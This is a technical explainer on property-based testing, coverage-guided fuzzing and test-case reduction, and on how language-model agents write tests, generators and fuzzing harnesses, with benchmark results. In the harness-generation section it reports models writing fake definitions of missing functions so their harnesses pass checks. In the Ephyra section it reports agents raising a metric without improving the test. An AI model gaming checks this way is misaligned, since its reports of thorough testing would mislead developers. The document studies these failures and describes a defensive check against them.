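| all 32-bit integers | 1 in 430 million | 1 in 2 million |

The narrowest range is by far the best for finding this fault. It would be useless against a fault that needs a number above 32,767, for which its $p$ is 0. A critic that doesn't know which faults exist can use both ranges:

```python
st.lists(st.integers(0, 9)) | st.lists(st.integers())
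```

If the generator uses each alternative half the time, $p$ for the fault that needs repeated numbers falls by at most half, and 200 lists will still almost certainly reveal it. About 100 of those lists will test for faults that need large numbers.

Hypothesis does better than the table's last row even with plain `st.integers()`, because it doesn't draw integers evenly. According to Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution*, it mixes integers of different sizes, favours the ends of a range, tries constants found in the source code, and copies parts of earlier inputs to produce equal values. Its developers recommend using the most general generator that fits the property, and limiting size only after a test has proved too slow, because they argue that people concentrate on the faults they already suspect. That is a good default, but Hypothesis's heuristics can't use a condition that is stated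 only in a library's manual.

Filters affect the formula in a less obvious way. Hypothesis replaces discarded inputs and doesn't count them, so a test that assumes its integer is even will draw about 200 integers to check 100. The number $n$ stays the same, but $p$ becomes the share of failing inputs among those that the filter keeps:

$$p' = \frac{\Pr(\text{kept and failing})}{\Pr(\text{kept})}$$

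Dropping lists with fewer than two elements raises $p'$ for `qsort`, since none of them can fail the property, but dropping lists with repeated elements lowers $p'$ to 0.

### PBT-Bench

Jing and colleagues built PBT-Bench to measure whether a model can use a sentence in the documentation to write a generator that triggers the fault. It has 100 problems based on 40 real Python libraries, into which they injected 365 faults. An agent gets the faulty library, its documentation and its existing tests, all of which pass. They chose only faults that a property-based test could in principle detect, and designed them so that default generators would seldom trigger them. They sorted the faults into three levels of difficulty.

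| Level | What triggers the fault | Faults | Average recall of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | One condition on the input, such as a range of values | 87 | 66% |
| L2 | Several conditions at once | 184 | 60% |
| L3 | A sequence of calls, or a comparison between runs | 94 | 51% |

Recall is the share of the injected faults that an agent finds. For each fault, the researchers run the agent's tests on the faulty library, repair only that fault, and run the tests again. The agent has found the fault if at least one test fails before the repair and passes after it. A test based on a misreading of the documentation normally fails both times, so it doesn't count as finding the fault. It doesn't lower recall either, so a critic could have high recall and still give its judge many false alarms.

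The faults are deliberately harder than ordinary ones. Jing and colleagues retired or redesigned every problem on which both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 found all the faults in a single trial run.

Eight models each attempted every problem three times under each of two prompts. The open prompt asked for a test that fails on the current library and would pass once the library was fixed, without mentioning property-based testing. The PBT prompt told the agent to cover the whole documented specification with Hypothesis tests, listed kinds of properties, and asked for at least five tests with 200 inputs each. The researchers added Claude Opus 4.8 later.

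| Model | Recall, open prompt | Recall, PBT prompt | Problems with every fault found, PBT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | 67.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 38.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | 25.7% |
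| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | 21.0% |

None of the eight original models used Hypothesis under the open prompt, so those results measure ordinary tests with hand-picked inputs. Sonnet 4.6 found 76.7% of the faults that way, and property-based testing added only 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 11.4). Grok 4.1 Fast did worse with the property-based testing prompt.

Opus 4.8 gained the most, 41.9 points, because under the open prompt it usually stopped after exposing one fault, which has little to do with generators. It wrote a median of two tests per problem, compared with eight for Sonnet 4.6, and it found at least one fault on 97% of the problems but every fault on only 12%. The open prompt's main instruction was to write "a test" that fails, though it also included a note that there might be several faults and a request to cover as many as possible.

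Jing and colleagues wrote a shorter version of the PBT prompt to find out which part mattered. It kept Hypothesis, the 200 inputs and the instruction to cover the specification, but left out the kinds of property, the target of five tests and the step-by-step template. The table gives recall on the problems they could evaluate under all three prompts.

| Model | Open prompt | Shorter PBT prompt | Full PBT prompt |
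|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 78.0% | 79.3% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.1% | 49.6% | 60.9% |

Opus 4.8 evidently knew how to write property-based tests and only needed to be asked for thorough ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of Hypothesis from that of the request for full coverage, though the model's habit of stopping early suggests that the request accounted for most of the effect. Qwen 3.6 Plus also benefited from the list of properties. Neither step made a statistically significant difference for Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek's drop was mostly due to problems with tool use, since 22% of its runs with the shorter prompt produced no test file. On the problems where it always produced one, its recall rose from 59.3% to 62.2% and then to 71.3%.

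Different models and prompts also miss different faults. Jing and colleagues count a fault as reliably found if a model finds it in at least two of three runs with the same prompt. Sonnet 4.6 reliably found 86.8% of the faults with the PBT prompt. Adding the faults it found with the open prompt raised this to 95.1%, and combining all eight original models under both prompts raised it to 99.5%. Most of the benefit came from running one model with both prompts, which takes little compute. But the judge would also receive the false alarms from every run, which these percentages don't include.

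Only two faults were never detected reliably. One is in the library bidict, which provides dictionaries that can be looked up in both directions. When the argument is another such dictionary, its `update` method replaces the existing contents instead of adding to them. About 70% of default inputs trigger the fault once a test makes that call, but the agents' tests rarely did, so finding it takes a different test rather than more inputs. The other fault is in tomlkit, which reads and writes configuration files. It appears only when a file splits one table into three or more sections with other tables in between. Random generators seldom produce such a file, so more inputs would help.

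### Filters and ranges that exclude the fault

Jing and colleagues sampled 160 faults that agents had missed under the PBT prompt, 20 for each original model, and classified the causes with a rule-based program. In 31% of the cases, the agent had used `assume` to discard the inputs that would have failed. In another 31%, the generator could not produce those inputs or was extremely unlikely to. Wrong assertions accounted for 21%, compared with 59% under the open prompt. These shares are approximate because there were only 20 cases per model and no human read each one, but the individual examples are clear.

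In a test of html5lib, Sonnet 4.6 wrote `assume(val1 != val2)`, but the fault appeared only when the two values were equal. In a test of a sorted list, it wrote `assume(query not in sl)`, but the fault affected lookups of elements already in the list. Both filters hide the fault, as the filter in the `qsort` example would. Such filters are tempting because equal values and existing elements look like awkward special cases, and excluding them makes a test easier to write. GLM 5.1 made this mistake in 15 of its 20 sampled failures.

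DeepSeek V3.2 made one input range too wide and another too narrow. It drew a cache's expiry time from all integers, so the test had almost no chance of hitting the few critical seconds. In another test, it drew text from an alphabet that left out control characters, which triggered the fault.

A critic's instructions should therefore ask it to test every documented claim, even after it has found a fault. For filters, Jing and colleagues suggest warning the agent not to discard inputs merely because they look suspicious, but they have not tested this change. Banning filters completely would cause false alarms, because some inputs really are invalid. A workable rule is to let the critic exclude an input only if it can quote the documentation that excludes it. The docstring of `qsort` does not exclude repeated elements, so a critic that followed this rule could not filter them out.

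The instructions can similarly tell the critic to draw values on both sides of any limit the manual mentions, if both sides are valid, and to keep a second generator for the full range. Once the tests exist, they can run on far more than 200 inputs without another call to the model. In one PBT-Bench problem on finite-field arithmetic, an agent targeted the right kind of polynomial, but only some random seeds produced a failing one within 200 inputs. Jing and colleagues suggest 1,000 or more inputs for such cases.

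### Letting agents tune the generator

The newest model in PBT-Bench is Opus 4.8. Naziri and colleagues used the later Opus 5, but on real programs whose total number of faults is unknown, so recall can't be calculated from the 65 new faults that developers confirmed. Filters also still hide some faults. The Clang test discards programs that fail to compile, so it misses cases where the compiler wrongly rejects a valid program. The PostgreSQL test has the same weakness.

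*Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a property-based testing library for Rust, developed at Datadog, in which agents improve a generator after measuring what it produces. Each generator comes with a function that decides whether an input is valid and with metrics that describe the inputs, such as the length of a web address or whether it contains a query string. A tool draws 10,000 inputs and checks that each is valid. Agents use the results to repair the generator, then change it step by step to improve the metrics and increase the amount of code that the inputs execute. For the database SQLite, this made it possible to generate whole database files directly, with SQLite's own integrity check as the test of validity.

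Keles reports 349 faults in 14 systems. In one campaign, agents worked on five systems for about eight hours with a budget of $100 each, and found 80 verified faults for $330 in total. Without a comparison with untuned generators, we can't tell from these numbers how much the tuning contributed. Keles expects that a similar loop around any other property-based testing library would give similar results.

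The definition of a valid input can hide faults too. A test of the web address parser ada-url counted an address as valid only if ada-url returned it unchanged. The test then compared ada-url with a reference parser on the valid addresses alone, so it would have missed any address that ada-url wrongly rejected or altered.

Keles also found that agents sometimes improved a metric without improving the test. For example, an agent that has to produce more addresses with query strings could add the same question mark to all of them. For `qsort`, the share of lists with repeated elements would be an excellent metric, but nobody would choose it without suspecting that repeated elements matter.

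## How coverage-guided fuzzing searches a large codebase

The agents in Keles's experiments measured 10,000 inputs at a time and then edited the generator. A coverage-guided fuzzer measures the effect of each input, and because it follows a fixed rule instead of consulting a model, it can test thousands of inputs a second. Two well-known fuzzers of this kind are AFL++, a successor to American Fuzzy Lop, and libFuzzer, part of the LLVM compiler project. libFuzzer's original developers now work on another fuzzer, Centipede, but LLVM still fixes important bugs in libFuzzer, according to LLVM's *libFuzzer*.

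### The fuzzing loop

Both fuzzers run roughly this loop:

```text
corpus = the seed inputs
seen   = the edges that the seed inputs execute, with rough counts

repeat until the time runs out:
    parent = choose an input from corpus
    child  = mutate(parent)
    outcome, edges = run the harness on child
    if outcome is a crash or a timeout:
        save child as a failing input
    else if edges contains anything that is not in seen:
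        add child to corpus
        add edges to seen
```

The user supplies sample inputs as seeds. LLVM recommends a varied mix of valid and invalid ones, such as small PNG, JPG and GIF files for a graphics library. To choose a parent, AFL++ ranks the corpus roughly by file size multiplied by running time, according to *AFL*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison course chapter. AFL++ then trims the chosen file as far as it can without changing how the program behaves on it, a step that AFL++'s *afl fuzz approach* describes but the pseudocode omits.

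A mutation is a random change to the parent, from flipping one bit to deleting, copying or overwriting whole stretches of the file. The harness is the code that passes the mutated file to the program under test. In libFuzzer, it is a function named `LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput`, which takes an array of bytes and uses them to call the library being tested, according to LLVM.

An edge is a jump from one block of code to another. The compiler instruments the program by adding a counter to each edge. Edge coverage can detect differences that line coverage misses. In `if (x < 0) x = -x; return x;`, a negative `x` executes every statement, but only a non-negative `x` takes the edge that skips the assignment. The counts also matter because some faults appear only when a loop runs many times. AFL++ groups the counts into ranges that roughly double in size, so running a loop 50 times instead of 5 counts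 as new behaviour, but running it 6 times does not.

The fuzzer adds new inputs to the corpus without automatically replacing old ones. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, this lets it explore features of a file format that could not occur together in one file.

The loop works only if the same input takes the same path each time. When the path also depends on timing or on other threads, the same input can reach different edges from run to run, so the fuzzer can't reliably identify inputs that reach something new. AFL++'s *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* recommends countermeasures when the share of stable edges falls below 80% or 90%. A deterministic harness also helps a critic because the judge can then reproduce the crash.

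### Finding a 32-bit constant

Suppose that a parser accepts only files that begin with the letters SORT:

```c
int parse(const uint8_t *d, size_t n) {
    if (n < 4)       return -1;
    if (d[0] != 'S') return -1;
    if (d[1] != 'O') return -1;
    if (d[2] != 'R') return -1;
    if (d[3] != 'T') return -1;
    return parse_body(d + 4, n - 4);
}
```

The four letters make up a 32-bit constant, so a blind guess succeeds with probability $1/2^{32}$. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ tries on average. Here that is about 4.3 billion tries, or about five days at 10,000 tries a second.

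A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the letters one at a time. The first file that begins with S takes a new edge, from the first letter's comparison to the second's, so the fuzzer keeps that file and mutates it further. A random byte is the right letter with probability 1/256. Four letters therefore take

$$4 \times 256 = 1{,}024$$

tries on average, or about a tenth of a second.

The figure of 1,024 is correct only if every mutation replaces exactly the byte that matters and the fuzzer always mutates the file with the most correct letters. If the fuzzer instead picks a random position in a 1,000-byte file, the average rises to about a million tries. If it also chooses evenly among 100 files in the corpus, it may need up to 100 times as many tries as that, but blind guessing would still need about 40 times more than this larger number.

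The assumption that each letter has its own comparison fails most badly in practice. Many programs read the four bytes as one number and compare it with the constant in a single step. A file with three correct letters then takes the same edge as a file with none, so coverage doesn't help and the fuzzer again needs 4.3 billion tries on average. AFL++ can either split large comparisons into single-byte ones when it compiles the program, or record the values that the program compares and copy them into the input.

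### Turning errors into crashes

The fuzzing loop detects only crashes and timeouts, but many memory errors cause neither. A program that reads one byte past the end of an array usually gets a meaningless value and continues. A sanitizer is instrumentation that makes the program crash when such an error occurs. AddressSanitizer checks for invalid memory access, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer for operations such as signed integer overflow, and MemorySanitizer for reads of memory that the program never initialized. One build can combine the first two, but MemorySanitizer needs a separate build.

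Sanitizers check properties that apply to every C or C++ program. To check a property of one particular program, the harness can contain an assertion. Here is a harness for a C++ version of the faulty quicksort:

```cpp
extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    std::vector<int> xs(data, data + size);   // each byte becomes an element
    std::vector<int> ys = quick_sort(xs);     // the faulty function
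    std::sort(xs.begin(), xs.end());          // the reference
    if (ys != xs) abort();                    // wrong result -> crash
    return 0;
}
```

The `abort` call makes the program fail on any input that contains the same byte twice. Edge coverage doesn't steer the fuzzer towards repeated bytes, but a byte has only 256 possible values, so about half of all random lists of 20 bytes contain a repeat.

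The fuzzer treats a failed assertion like any other crash, so a critic can write a property from the documentation as an assertion and leave the search to the fuzzer.

### Fuzzing through a generator

The quicksort harness can use raw bytes because every sequence of bytes gives a valid list. When the target is a compiler, most mutations of a valid program produce an invalid one, so the fuzzer spends nearly all its time testing the code that reports syntax errors.

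Zest and JQF, two tools for Java that Rohan Padhye, Caroline Lemieux and colleagues published in 2019, solve this by putting a generator between the fuzzer and the program. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026), written with Padhye, explains the method. A generator normally uses a random number source to make each decision, such as how many functions a test program should have. JQF makes that source read from a sequence of bytes, so the same bytes always produce the same input. The fuzzer mutates the bytes, and the generator turns them into a valid input.

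A generator might read one byte as the length of a list and the following bytes as its elements, so the bytes 3, 7, 1, 9 give the list `[7, 1, 9]`. If a mutation changes the third byte to 7, the list becomes `[7, 7, 9]`, which is still valid and makes the faulty quicksort fail. In a more complicated generator, changing an early byte can alter the meaning of all the later ones, leaving the new input with little in common with its parent. This weakens the method, because coverage guidance relies on small steps from inputs that already worked.

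HypoFuzz is a coverage-guided fuzzer for Python. It runs a project's existing Hypothesis tests, mutates the choices that generated earlier inputs, and keeps the inputs that reach new code. It can run for days rather than stopping after a fixed number of inputs, and it divides its time among the tests. It stores failing inputs where Hypothesis will find them, so the developer's next ordinary test run reproduces the failure. A critic that has already written Hypothesis tests can run HypoFuzz on them without writing anything new.

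### Code that no input can reach

A fuzzer varies the input, but the harness determines which functions are called and in what order. In a large library, the harness often limits the search. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzAgent*, give an example from the compression library zlib. A harness sets up a data stream and calls `deflate`, the function that compresses it. Part of `deflate` handles an optional file header and runs only if the caller has supplied one with `deflateSetHeader`. The harness never makes that call, so no mutation of the input can execute that code. Function-level coverage would still count `deflate` as covered.

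People have mostly written harnesses by hand. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, had reported more than 50,000 bugs by 2026. Before fuzzing starts, each project needs a build script, harnesses, seed inputs and usually a dictionary of keywords or special byte sequences for the fuzzer to insert. A language model can take over much of this work. It can choose which functions to test, write the harnesses, work out why a branch never runs and write generators for complicated formats.

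OSS-Fuzz-Gen, also from Google, was an early system that used a model to write harnesses. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model receives the target function's definition, examples of its use, the relevant header files and a sample harness. It writes a harness, which the system compiles and runs briefly. If either step fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

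Yang and colleagues tested systems that generate fuzzing harnesses, using GPT-5 Mini on 243 functions, each from a different OSS-Fuzz project. They counted a harness as a success if it compiled, called the target function, ran for 60 seconds without crashing, increased coverage and passed a further check of its meaning. With three attempts per function, OSS-Fuzz-Gen succeeded on 55.4% of the C functions and 54.5% of the C++ functions, while the researchers' own system, HarnessAgent, succeeded on 87.7% and 81.5%. HarnessAgent lets the model look up definitions and headers as needed, and it tries to distinguish errors in the harness from errors in the project's build script.

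When models couldn't find a function they needed, they sometimes passed the checks by writing a fake version of it in the harness. In a smaller experiment on 85 functions, where the models had almost no information about the library, 24 of DeepSeek V3.2's 61 apparently successful harnesses contained fake definitions, as did 10 of GPT-5 Mini's 56. If the fake replaces the target function, the fuzzer tests the model's own code and can run indefinitely without finding a fault in the library. Yang and colleagues added a program that parses each harness and rejects it if it defines a function with the target's name. If a critic reports that it fuzzed a function for a day and found nothing, the judge should ask for the same check.

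### FuzzAgent

FuzzAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, starts from a library's source code and automates the whole process:

1. One agent writes a script that builds the library with instrumentation and sanitizers. Two others collect a dictionary and seed inputs, mostly from related projects on the web.
2. Another agent writes a harness, and the fuzzer runs it until it crashes, coverage stops growing or an hour has passed.
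3. If there was no crash, an agent studies the coverage, chooses one gap and describes what the next harness should do about it.
4. If there was a crash, an agent uses a debugger to decide whether the library or the harness caused it. The system then repairs the harness or saves a bug report.

The coverage agent first looks for public functions that lead to a lot of unexecuted code. Once the harnesses have called 90% of the public functions, or three rounds in a row have called no new ones, the agent turns to the largest block of branches that has never run. It reads backwards from that block to find the condition that keeps the block from running, then looks for public functions that could change that condition. For zlib, this gives the sequence `deflateInit2`, `deflateSetHeader`, `deflate`.

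The next harness must also make these calls correctly, so the model works out how to create each object, which calls must share it, what order the calls go in and when to release the memory. Lyu and colleagues tested this step separately by having the model write harnesses for randomly chosen functions. A harness covered 4,585 branches on average when they told the model to trace these dependencies, compared with 2,248 when they didn't.

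Lyu and colleagues ran FuzzAgent on 20 C and C++ libraries with 9.5 million lines of code in total, in five rounds of 24 hours each. It completed every round without human help. The model, DeepSeek V3.2, cost an average of $3.17 per library, not counting the computer time for fuzzing. FuzzAgent's harnesses covered 179,619 branches, 45.1% more than the 123,792 covered by OSS-Fuzz's existing harnesses. The OSS-Fuzz baseline was strong because each harness ran for 24 hours on its own processor core, with the dictionaries and seeds that OSS-Fuzz had collected. OSS-Fuzz-Gen covered only 61,678 branches, about half as many as the existing harnesses, and cost about $10 per library.

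The paper's headline comparisons with some other model-based systems are less fair. For example, FuzzAgent's 73.2% lead over PromptFuzz is based on totals for all 20 libraries, although PromptFuzz could run only 16 of them. On the 15 libraries that every system completed, the lead was 48.4%.

Feedback accounted for part of FuzzAgent's result. When the researchers removed only the coverage agent, total coverage fell by about 18%. A better model, GLM-5.2, helped by about as much, raising coverage to 212,187 branches. Coverage also varied by chance. A library's coverage typically varied by about 10% between rounds because the model wrote different harnesses, but by only about 1% when the same harnesses were fuzzed repeatedly. A critic with extra time would therefore do better to write a second set of harnesses than to run the first set again.

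Even so, FuzzAgent executed only about 27% of the 660,754 branches in the 20 libraries. In the image-processing library OpenCV, which has more than three million lines of code, it executed about 5%.

### From coverage to confirmed faults

The five rounds produced 1,098 crash reports. FuzzAgent removed duplicates and crashes it attributed to faulty harnesses, then presented 128 as faults in the libraries. Lyu and colleagues accepted 102 of these after their own checks and the maintainers' replies, and maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90. The most common kinds were integer overflows (32) and buffer overflows (22), which a program can often survive unless a sanitizer stops it. The researchers triggered seven of the 21 faults in the video library libaom through its own command-line tools, without a harness.

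So the extra coverage did come with confirmed faults, but the two were only loosely related, as these libraries show:

| Library | Branches, existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses | Branches, FuzzAgent | Faults found by FuzzAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx (video) | 11,677 | 15,680 | 28 |
| libaom (video) | 11,122 | 33,308 | 21 |
| liblouis (braille translation) | 4,687 | 4,911 | 8 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 35,983 | 18,227 | 6 |
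| SQLite (database) | 17,690 | 26,197 | 1 |
| curl (data transfer) | 5,126 | 6,699 | 0 |
| All 20 libraries | 123,792 | 179,619 | 102 |

The two video libraries account for almost half of the faults. Covering 8,500 more branches in SQLite, which its developers test exceptionally thoroughly, led to one fault, while covering 224 more in liblouis led to eight. FuzzAgent found six faults in OpenSSL even though it covered only half as much of the code as the existing harnesses did. It may have called functions that those harnesses don't call, or called the same ones differently.

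The existing harnesses found no faults during the experiment. Google runs them continuously, so developers have presumably fixed most of the faults they can find, and the result doesn't mean the harnesses are bad. A newly written harness has an advantage because nobody has run it before.

The size of a coverage gain also depends on which code one counts. Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing*, had agents write harnesses for seven functions in six Java libraries, at about $3.20 each. The median gain over OSS-Fuzz's harnesses was 26% counting only the code that ran during calls to the target function, and 6% counting the whole package. One of the larger differences came from ANTLR, a parser generator. The OSS-Fuzz harness builds a grammar from the input, then a parser from the grammar, but the first step always failed,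 so it never reached the second. The agents' harness built valid grammars and reached the second step.

Those harnesses found three faults in 12 hours, two in the command-line parser commons-cli and one in the HTML parser jsoup. Loose and colleagues checked the faults themselves and do not report a response from the developers. In a separate campaign on 11 libraries, Yang and colleagues found 15 faults and got 43 false alarms.

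All three systems search only for crashes, sanitizer errors or unexpected exceptions. Loose and colleagues leave harnesses that check other properties to future work. Such harnesses could find much more, since most of Naziri and colleagues' reports were about wrong results.

### Generators written by agents

For programs with complicated input formats, a model can write the generator as well as the harness. Vikram tested this with a system called Gentoo on seven Java programs, including a JSON parser, two programs that process JavaScript, and a compiler for ChocoPy, a small version of Python with declared types. Gentoo gives Claude Opus 4.5 the source code and up to an hour to write, test and improve a JQF generator. A generator cost between $7.54 and $12.84 on average, depending on how much feedback the agent received.

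In two of Gentoo's three versions, this feedback includes how many inputs took each side of important branches. For example, the ChocoPy compiler has a branch for adding two lists with different element types, such as `[1, 2] + ["hello"]`. Only 24 of the 822 inputs that reached the condition took that branch, which shows the agent what to generate more often. The feedback improved the generators in 74% of runs. But the version without it reached similar coverage, so the agent's first reading of the source code probably contributed most.

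The baselines were generators that people had written for earlier research papers. Gentoo covered significantly more branches on four of the seven programs. For Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, the gain was 31%, because the agent found rarely used language constructs in the source code and generated them. The largest gain, 148%, was on a decompressor for BZip2 files, but the human-written generator for it produced only random bytes. On BCEL, a library for Java bytecode, Gentoo covered 54% fewer branches than the baseline. The human-written generator used the library's own functions for building valid class files, while the agent wrote the files byte by byte and mostly produced invalid ones.

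Vikram also ran every generator both with coverage guidance and with purely random choices. Guidance increased coverage by 40% on average for the human-written generators, but by no more than 2% for the agents' generators, which was not statistically significant. The 40% includes a 229% gain for the random bytes fed to the BZip2 decompressor, and without that program the average is about 9%. The paper's subtitle, *Generators Are All You Need*, is therefore rather a strong claim for seven programs with five runs each, but the basic explanation is convincing that if a generator already produces valid and varied inputs, mutation can add little coverage.

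This is consistent with the 18% that FuzzAgent lost without its coverage agent. FuzzAgent uses coverage to decide which functions the next harness should call, and even a perfect generator can't reach `deflateSetHeader` if the harness wasn't written to call it. A critic with a good generator loses little by leaving out coverage-guided mutation, but it should still check which parts of the library its tests never execute.

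Vikram measured only coverage and reported no faults, so whether Gentoo's generators would expose more of them than the human-written ones remains unknown.

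## How a failing input is reduced to a small one

The first input that makes a test fail is usually much larger than necessary. Long, varied lists are useful for triggering faults, but most of each list is irrelevant to the failure, as may be a megabyte of a fuzzer's crashing file. Reduction, which users of property-based testing call shrinking, removes as much of this material as it can before anyone looks at the input.

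### Smaller inputs and local minima

A reducer needs a failing input and a test that decides whether another input still shows the failure. MacIver (2021), in *Some Theory of Test-Case Reduction*, calls this the interestingness test. If $U$ is the set of inputs that it accepts and $x$ is one of them, a reducer is a function $r$ with

$$r(U, x) \in U$$

The result should also be simpler than $x$, which requires an order that ranks inputs by simplicity. A common choice is shortlex order, which puts shorter sequences first and compares sequences of equal length at the first position where they differ. In this order, `[9, 9]` comes before `[0, 0, 0]`, and `[0, 0]` comes before `[0, 7]`.

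Finding the smallest failing input would mean testing nearly every candidate. A list of 50 elements has $2^{50}$ sublists, which would take about 3,600 years to test at 10,000 a second. Reducers instead try small changes, keep each one that preserves the failure, and stop when none of the changes they can make does. The result is a local minimum. A smaller failing input may exist, but to reach it the reducer would have to make several changes at once or pass through an input that doesn't fail.

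MacIver (2020), who created Hypothesis, describes a test of three integers where Hypothesis reported (5, 6, 5) on one run and (0, 4, 0) on another. The second is probably the simplest failing input, but Hypothesis can't reliably reduce every failing input to it. The claim on Hypothesis's website that it reports "the simplest possible" failing example is therefore too strong, although it often holds for simple faults.

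### Delta debugging

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, introduced the best-known reduction method, delta debugging. Their minimizing algorithm, ddmin, works like this:

1. Split the input into $n$ chunks, starting with $n = 2$.
2. Test each chunk alone. If one fails, keep only that chunk and go back to step 1 with $n = 2$.
3. Otherwise, test the input with each chunk removed in turn. If it still fails without one of them, discard that chunk and continue with $n - 1$ chunks (but at least two).
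4. If nothing worked, double $n$ and try again. Stop when every chunk is a single element and no removal preserves the failure.

Suppose Hypothesis finds that the faulty `qsort` fails on `[31, 7, -4, 18, 7, 52, 0, 26]`, which contains 7 twice. The table shows how ddmin reduces this list and omits lists it has already tested.

| Chunks | Lists tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `[31, 7, -4, 18]`, `[7, 52, 0, 26]` | No failure, rejected |
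| 4 | `[31, 7]`, `[-4, 18]`, `[7, 52]`, `[0, 26]` | No failure, rejected |
| 4 | `[-4, 18, 7, 52, 0, 26]` | No failure, rejected |
| 4 | `[31, 7, 7, 52, 0, 26]` | Failure, accepted |
| 3 | `[31, 7, 0, 26]` | No failure, rejected |
| 3 | `[31, 7, 7, 52]` | Failure, accepted |
| 4 | `[31]`, `[7]`, `[52]` | No failure, rejected |
| 4 | `[7, 7, 52]` | Failure, accepted |
| 3 | `[7, 7]` | Failure, accepted |

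After 15 test runs, ddmin stops at `[7, 7]`. This list is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. Since ddmin only deletes elements, it can't replace the sevens with simpler numbers.

In the worst case, ddmin needs $n^2 + 3n$ test runs for an input of $n$ elements. In the best case, a single element causes the failure by itself, and ddmin finds it by binary search in at most $2 \log_2 n$ runs. For 1,000 elements, that is about a million runs in the worst case and at most 20 in the best.

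Real cases lie in between. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the same work, Zeller reduced a C program that crashed the compiler GCC from 755 characters to 77 in 733 runs. Often most of the runs come at the end and remove little, so a critic that can make only a limited number of runs can stop its reducer well before it finishes. For a random file that crashed the UNIX utility FLEX, ddmin got from a million characters to 2,122 in 494 runs, then took more than 10,000 further runs to remove one more character.

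A 1-minimal input can still be large. In *AutoDiDact*, Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026) started with a 95.4 KiB C program that crashed GCC. Byte-level delta debugging stopped at 45,061 bytes after 232,803 runs. No single remaining byte could be removed without losing the crash, because many deletions keep the C valid only when made together, such as removing an opening bracket and its closing one.

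Their tool, AutoDiDact, infers such structure from the failure itself. It inserts a space at various positions, and wherever the program still crashes the compiler, it assumes a boundary between two words or symbols. Similar experiments show which symbols must appear in pairs. On the same C program, AutoDiDact reached 151 bytes in 3,023 runs. That case is extreme, but on the 75 inputs where the method found a usable separator, its results were on average (geometric mean) 83% smaller than those of byte-level delta debugging. It found a separator in almost none of the binary files.

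### Shrinking generated inputs

Reduction can also turn a real counterexample into a false alarm by making the input invalid. Take the earlier property that `(a // b) * b` equals `a`, whose generator computes `a` as `b * q`. Suppose a faulty division routine fails on `a = 12` and `b = 4`. If the reducer lowers `a` to 6, the property will fail again, but it would fail for a correct routine too, because 4 doesn't divide 6.

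Later versions of QuickCheck attach shrinking to types. Each type has a function that lists simpler versions of a value, so for the integer 12 it might return 0, 6, 9 and 11. The function has no information about the generator that produced the 12, and it can return values that break a precondition the generator enforced. The programmer therefore has to repeat the precondition in the test or write a special shrinking function.

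The Haskell library Hedgehog uses integrated shrinking, in which each generator returns a value together with a tree of simpler values that obey the same rules. Mapping a function over the generator also applies it to the whole tree, so `a` remains a multiple of `b`. The method is weaker when one draw depends on another, as in the earlier generator that draws a list and then a position in it. If the list becomes shorter, the library has to generate a new position, and the failure may disappear.

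Hypothesis records the choices that the generator made and simplifies those. MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, explain the method with a simplified list generator. Before each element, it chooses 1 to continue or 0 to stop, so `[7, 7]` comes from the choices 1, 7, 1, 7, 0. Hypothesis edits this sequence and runs the generator again. From the point where ddmin stopped, the reduction could continue like this:

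| Edited choices | List | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 7, 0 | `[7]` | No failure, rejected |
| 1, 0, 1, 7, 0 | `[0, 7]` | No failure, rejected |
| 1, 7, 1, 0, 0 | `[7, 0]` | No failure, rejected |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | `[0, 0]` | Failure, accepted |

The reducer has to lower both sevens in one step, because changing only one removes the repetition. The result here is the smallest failing input, since a list needs at least two elements to contain a repeat and Hypothesis treats 0 as the simplest integer.

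The generator produces every reduced input, so each one is an input it could have drawn originally. In the division example, the reducer simplifies `b` and `q`, and the generator computes `a` from them. In the other example, the generator again draws a position that fits the list. If an edited sequence is too short for the generator to finish, Hypothesis rejects the edit. An unsound generator can still produce invalid inputs during reduction, as it can during the search.

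The generator's design affects how well reduction works. If the list generator chose a length first and then drew that many elements, deleting an element would require two edits in different places. With a separate choice before each element, the reducer can delete an element by removing one adjacent pair of choices.

MacIver and Donaldson compared Hypothesis with C-Reduce and Picire, two reducers that edit text directly. Picire implements delta debugging. They used 200 C programs that exposed compiler faults and 200 Python programs that exposed a fault in a code formatter. The table gives the average size in bytes, after formatting.

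| Reducer | C programs | Python programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,964 | 417 |
| Picire | 345 | 76 |
| C-Reduce | 120 | 71 |
| Hypothesis | 812 | 72 |

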